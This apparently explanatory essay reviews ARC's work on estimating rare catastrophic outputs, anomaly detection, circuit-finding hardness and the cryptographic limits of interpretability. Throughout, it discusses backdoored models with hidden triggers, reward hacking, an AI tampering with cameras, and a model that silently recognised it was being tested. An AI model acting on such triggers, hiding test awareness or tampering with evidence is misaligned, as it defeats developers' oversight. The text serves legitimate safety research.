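Wu and Hilton give two reasons to care about outputs that never appear in training. A widely used system may handle far more inputs than its developers could test, and inputs that were rare in training may become common after release, sometimes because people seek them out. Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* uses the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. To catch such a model, Wu and Hilton suggest estimating the probability of catastrophe over a distribution broad enough to give at least a tiny probability to every input the model might receive in use. The definition of catastrophe would then have to be strict enough that no harmless model could satisfy it by accident.

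### Rare tokens in small transformers

In 2024, Wu and Hilton tested several methods for estimating how often a transformer outputs a particular token on random inputs. The transformers had one, two or four layers, were trained on web text and computer code, and always output the token with the highest score. The researchers used eight kinds of random input, including hexadecimal characters, Spanish words and Python code ending in a colon. Each input was 21 to 34 tokens long, and its tokens were independent of one another.

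To estimate the true probabilities, the researchers ran each model on 2<sup>32</sup> inputs (about 4.3 billion) of each kind. They then chose 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could use only 2<sup>16</sup> runs of the model (65,536), so the target would usually not appear in plain sampling. The estimates of the true probabilities are themselves rough for the rarest tokens, because a one-in-a-billion token would appear only about four times in 4.3 billion runs.

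Two of the methods use importance sampling, which makes promising inputs more common and then corrects for this. For example, if a method makes an input 1,000 times more likely than normal, each appearance of that input counts as a thousandth of a hit. One method treats each position in the input separately and favours tokens that raise the target's score. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time, so it can also exploit combinations of tokens. Its search step comes from a technique for finding prompts that break a model's safety training.

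The other two methods make their estimates without looking for bad inputs. Quadratic logit decomposition (QLD) records the model's internal activity just before the output step on ordinary inputs. It splits each record into two uncorrelated parts, one along a direction that matters for the target token and one containing everything else. It then presumes that the parts are independent and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 records into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the target. Sorting the first parts lets QLD calculate this share without checking every combination. The last method, a simple baseline, fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

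Both importance sampling methods did better than QLD, which did better than the bell curve. The bell curve was barely better than giving the same well-chosen number for every token. Of the two importance sampling methods, the one that treats positions separately did better on smaller models and the random walk did better on larger ones, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in larger models. Results varied a lot between kinds of input.

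The scoring rule depends on the ratio of the true probability to the estimate, and it gives underestimates a larger penalty. The penalty is 6.7 points for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. It would be infinite for an estimate of zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's outputs before scoring them, using a formula fitted to the true probabilities.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would have the true probabilities in practice, since the method is supposed to estimate them. They replace the score with one that stays finite when the estimate is zero and lets the user choose how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. They also found that importance sampling often fails to find any input that produces the rarest tokens, and so returns zero.

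They criticize QLD's presumption of independence. The two parts of each record are uncorrelated but can still be related in other ways. A few extreme values tend to dominate the internal activity of language models, and if both parts are extreme on the same inputs, combining them as if they were independent gives the wrong frequencies. In the experiments, this mostly led to overestimates for rare tokens.

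Parulekar and Liu's method breaks a rare event into a chain of less rare ones. For example, an event with a probability of one in a billion can be split into nine steps, each with a probability of one in ten. The method starts with a population of typical internal states, keeps those closest to producing the target, makes varied copies of them and repeats. The copies have to remain plausible under a distribution fitted to the model's ordinary activity. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the method beat the strongest earlier method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, QLD could still do better, because its errors tend to be overestimates.

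These are the most direct tests of low probability estimation on trained language models, but the behaviour they test is only a single token, which a developer could filter out. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that the outputs people worry about involve long texts or actions in the world. Both QLD and the newer method also assume that unseen activity follows a pattern fitted to activity on ordinary inputs, so neither is mechanistic in ARC's current sense. If a trigger activates a part of the network that was inactive in every recorded run, both methods could miss it. ARC's later estimators avoid this problem by working from the weights, but so far they have succeeded only on networks with random weights.

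### Estimates too small to train on

ARC also wants to train models to lower the estimated probability of catastrophe. With importance sampling, this amounts to finding bad inputs and training on them, which developers already do in adversarial training. An estimate that doesn't depend on finding bad inputs could allow training against failures that nobody can trigger. Wu and Hilton see this as a reason to keep working on methods like QLD, even though importance sampling outperformed them.

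In 2025, Matolcsi, the former ARC researcher, thought this idea was promising with much simpler tools than ARC has in mind, but doubted the ambitious version. One of Matolcsi's objections uses an old example of Christiano's, in which an AI system behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. The system can easily check a proposed answer by multiplying. Each factor has about 1,024 bits, so a random string of that length has about a 10<sup>−308</sup> chance of being one of them.

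Even an exact estimate of this probability would be useless for training, because the signal would be far too weak to change the model's behaviour. The example also shows how cryptographic hardness can matter in a model that nobody has obfuscated, since the world already contains many hard problems and they don't have to arise from training.

Here the explanation could succeed even though the estimate is useless. A good explanation of the model would include the multiplication check and what follows from it. One could then estimate the probability of a catastrophe given that the check succeeds, which would be close to 1. But a person or program would first have to identify that condition as the one to examine. ARC acknowledges the problem and expects to need a more sophisticated form of low probability estimation. Matolcsi knew of no specific proposal for one.

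Matolcsi also questions where the input distributions would come from. In ARC's plan, an attacker proposes distributions on which the model might misbehave, without having to name a specific bad input. Describing a varied distribution of realistic situations is already hard, and predicting that a model will misbehave on one without having an example is harder.

Someone also has to define what counts as a catastrophe. Wu and Hilton point out that a second model can provide a formal definition. For instance, "the model writes buggy code" could mean that GPT-4 answers yes when asked whether the code has bugs. ARC has considered using a weaker, trusted model that judges every action reliably but too slowly for everyday use. According to ARC's June 2026 overview, the question of what to align a model to is the most neglected part of the agenda.

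### Anomaly detection without a conjecture

A program that could reliably flag outputs produced by an unusual mechanism would address both deceptive alignment and reward hacking, where a system gets high scores in ways its developers didn't intend.

According to the researcher who wrote ARC's overview, nobody had managed to state this hope as a precise mathematical conjecture by June 2026, and there was no serious evidence for it. The researcher couldn't explain how the method would work and suspected that nobody else at ARC could. Many colleagues were still optimistic, but most work on it had stopped while ARC tried to understand why models perform well. The overview lists anomaly detection as an optional part of the plan.

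Nobody has formally defined anomaly detection, so no theorem can rule it out. The closest result is the 2024 theorem that an efficient defender can't always recognise a backdoor trigger, even when given the trigger and the program's complete code. The theorem would apply to any definition that required anomaly detection to work on every finished program. It might not apply to a method that used information from the process of making the program.

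False alarms are a more ordinary problem, since harmless new situations can also involve new mechanisms, as Xu acknowledged. If an agent takes a million actions a day and one in a thousand relies on a harmless new mechanism, the detector raises 1,000 false alarms a day. Developers could widen the explanation to cover these cases, but too wide an explanation might also cover tampering.

Matolcsi describes how this could happen. People routinely explain events by what somebody is trying to do. For example, they expect food on the shop's shelves tomorrow because competent staff are responsible for stocking it, and they don't need to know the staff's route to the warehouse. An automatic explanation of a complicated world would probably need steps like this too. But if an AI system guards a diamond, and reassuring camera footage is explained by the system being competent and trying to produce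 such footage, the explanation holds equally well whether the diamond is safe or the system has tampered with the cameras. Matolcsi never found out which explanations of this kind ARC would accept.

### Finding circuits, and settling for less

Most interpretability researchers want something other than an estimator. A common goal is to find a circuit, a small part of a network that is responsible for some behaviour. In 2024, Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham showed that many versions of this task are NP-hard or worse for multilayer perceptrons, including finding the smallest circuit that preserves the network's output on a single input. Several versions stay hard even if an approximate answer is enough.

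A small example shows why finding the smallest circuit is hard. Suppose each unit in one layer stands for a team, and each unit in the next layer stands for a job. A job's unit activates if at least one team that can do the job is active, and the output unit activates if every job's unit does. On an input that activates all the teams, the smallest circuit that keeps the output on must contain the smallest set of teams that can together do all the jobs. Finding that set is a standard NP-hard problem.

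Less demanding versions of the problem are easy to solve. For example, one can find a circuit with at least one indispensable unit by removing units one by one until the output changes, then putting the last one back. This takes at most one run of the network per unit, but the circuit might still be nearly as large as the whole network, so it may not explain much.

Adolfi and colleagues' hardness results apply to the worst case, and they mostly concern finding the *smallest* circuit, which neither ARC nor most interpretability researchers need. They rule out an efficient method that always finds the best circuit, but not methods that find good circuits in ordinary networks.

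The largest interpretability teams have lowered their ambitions anyway, for practical reasons. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), by Smith and seven colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes how their team moved from reverse-engineering whole networks to working on problems where it could measure progress. ARC released its AlgZoo networks after this debate, as test cases for anyone still seeking complete explanations.

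Anthropic's team made a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to aim for a full account of how models work and now favours research likely to improve safety within about 18 months. A full account has proved difficult, and partial ones are now urgently needed. Newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their written reasoning may catch fewer problems. The team also has to investigate real incidents, which often depend on what a model was representing internally when it acted.

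One of the more successful partial methods translates internal activity into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains two language models together. One describes a pattern of activity in words, and the other has to reconstruct the pattern from the description. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model recognised that it was being tested but didn't mention it, and other methods supported these findings. On a benchmark that requires investigating a deliberately misaligned model, AI agents with this tool outperformed baselines.

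Training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't directly reward truthful descriptions, so a fluent description can be wrong. An estimator given misleading arguments poses a similar problem of trust. Lindsey says that Anthropic now monitors its deployed models using monitors based on tools of this kind, but that they aren't reliable enough to be the main defence.

No theorem in logic or cryptography prevents useful monitoring like this, because the monitors are not claimed to catch everything. The theorems would matter if a developer treated a clean result as proof that a model contained no hidden trigger.

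### Objections that need no cryptography

Matolcsi worried mainly about facts that have no explanation inside the network. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because of what happened in American politics, and the weights only record the result. A method for finding explanations therefore has to treat some regularities as given. But if it also treats "the model behaves well when asked to" as given, it explains nothing that matters for safety.

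A related problem is how to divide limited effort among the things that do have explanations. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity causes both. A search rewarded for deeper explanations might use all its effort rediscovering Newton's theory and never reach the part of the network that could contain deception. ARC hoped to direct the search by connecting the model to a slow but reliable catastrophe detector and tracing back whatever affected the detector's output. Matolcsi saw no way to do that.

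Estimates also depend on facts about the data. Suppose an explanation shows that a model does something terrible when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unkind and extremely unnecessary, and each property appears in two of 10,000 sample prompts. If the properties are independent, all three occur together in about eight prompts in a trillion. If they always occur together, the figure is two in 10,000, which is 25 million times higher. The model's weights need not determine which figure is closer to the truth. ARC replied that its methods need only as much information about the correlation as the model has. Matolcsi still couldn't explain what that meant after more than a year at ARC.

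Matolcsi put the chance that the ambitious plan would work at about zero, and reported that colleagues who stayed usually put it at 10 to 20%. One of them agreed that any realistic application to AI safety would have to deal with facts about data.

After returning to ARC in 2026, Christiano replied that the plan had become bolder and easier to refute. ARC now intends to explain all purely computational behaviour, so it no longer has to choose which parts to explain. It would learn only facts about the data by observation, and it wants these facts to be as simple as possible. "Obama follows Barack" is a simple fact that takes up a small part of a model's parameters, but "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a method that selects for simple facts wouldn't treat it as a basic fact about the world.

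ARC's June overview argues that it is reasonable to learn about the natural world from samples but not to trust a model on the same basis. Training has adjusted the model's parameters to produce results that look good to people, and possibly to fool them, while nothing has adjusted the natural world in that way.

For example, suppose an input follows a bell curve with a known variance of 1 and an unknown mean, which is actually 0, and a model fails when the input is above 5. The true probability of failure is about 2.9 in 10 million, so 10,000 samples will almost certainly contain no failures. But the same samples can be used to estimate the mean to within about 0.01, and a failure probability calculated from that estimate is typically within about 5% of the true value.

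The calculation depends on knowing that the data follow a bell curve even far from the centre, where there are no samples. The three-property example has the same weakness, since its estimate depends on a correlation in a region with few samples. Some of the data also come from people trying to make the system fail, who don't behave like the natural world. The overview says ARC has spent very little time on real data, although ARC now sees a series of well-defined technical questions there.

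Christiano's reply makes the claim easier to test. If ARC can't explain networks that work in a closed environment, such as a Python interpreter, it can no longer attribute the failure to facts about the outside world. The early evidence on such networks is not encouraging, because most AlgZoo networks remain unexplained even though they learn from lists of random numbers and so contain no facts about the world.

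### Worst cases and ordinary networks

ARC usually assumes the worst about anything it doesn't know, such as how future AI systems will generalise. Dmitry Vaintrob, who had helped extend ARC's early result about triangles in graphs, argued that this makes the problem harder than it needs to be. He thought real networks are probably special, like other systems that physicists have learned to describe. For example, they might have many approximate symmetries, or behave in separate ways at different scales. A theory of all possible networks would ignore the features that make the real ones understandable.

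Vaintrob argued that training could remove fragile features that a theory relied on, such as a parameter being exactly zero, but not robust ones. This was a reply to the usual objection that training could remove any convenient feature. Some important properties in physics survive any small change to a system, and only a large, noticeable change destroys them. If trained networks have such properties, a model couldn't lose them unnoticed.

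Hilton agreed that work based on experiments with real models is more promising overall. But many such methods could depend on the same facts about today's systems, and would then all fail if those facts changed. Since most safety research already relies on such experiments, Hilton thought some groups should work from worst-case assumptions. Hilton also argued that complicated networks don't necessarily need complicated methods, since gradient descent, the procedure that produces them, is simple.

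Hilton's case relied partly on interpretability's poor record of beating simpler methods at practical tasks. That was a fair point at the time, but the 2026 results on auditing weaken it. The dispute has also narrowed because ARC's best estimators now work on average over random networks and have no worst-case guarantee.

The importance of the cryptographic limits then depends on whether ordinary training produces the kind of structure that cryptographers build on purpose. So far, there is little evidence that it does. In *Are Neural Networks Collision Resistant?*, Benedetti, Bogdanov and colleagues (2025) come closest to a positive answer. They study a single-layer network whose weights are all 1 or −1 and look for two different sets of weights that give the same labels to the same random data. For some settings, they give evidence that such pairs exist but that efficient algorithms can't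 find them. The two algorithms they tried failed even earlier than their theory predicted.

This is a plausible new source of hard problems for cryptography, but it isn't evidence about ordinary training. The network uses an activation function that keeps switching between 1 and −1 as its input grows, which the researchers chose for its cryptographic properties. The data are random, and the hard task is to find weights that match them, not to explain weights that already exist.

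The obstacles found in studies of trained networks are more ordinary. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) examines connections that look important in the weights but are useless or harmful to the model's behaviour. They arise because a network packs many features into a limited number of dimensions. They can join features that never occur together in real text, which makes the weights misleading to read. But no secret key is involved. Researchers can measure a connection's effect on the outputs, and the paper uses this measurement to separate the useful connections from the rest.

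Cammarata is more optimistic in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that researchers misread early evidence as showing that networks pack unrelated concepts together arbitrarily. In the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image model, almost no units were easy to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with model size and training data unchanged, 99 to 100% were. Cammarata presents the argument as a working hypothesis and thinks most units in far larger models are understandable too. Even if that is right, knowing what each unit responds to would not by itself show how often a rare combination of units will cause a failure.

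Kaneko's experiments also suggest that ordinary training has trouble learning cryptographic rules from labelled examples, but they don't cover structure that arises in other ways. Obfuscators are efficient, so the fact that training is also efficient doesn't show that it can't hide anything.

The lack of examples is only weak evidence, because no efficient test could distinguish a network with a perfectly hidden trigger from a normal one. Researchers can get better evidence by training many networks in the ordinary way on tasks with a known but rarely used rule, then checking how often analysis of the finished weights recovers it. Failure to recover the rule wouldn't prove that it was cryptographically hidden, since a method can also miss rules that aren't.
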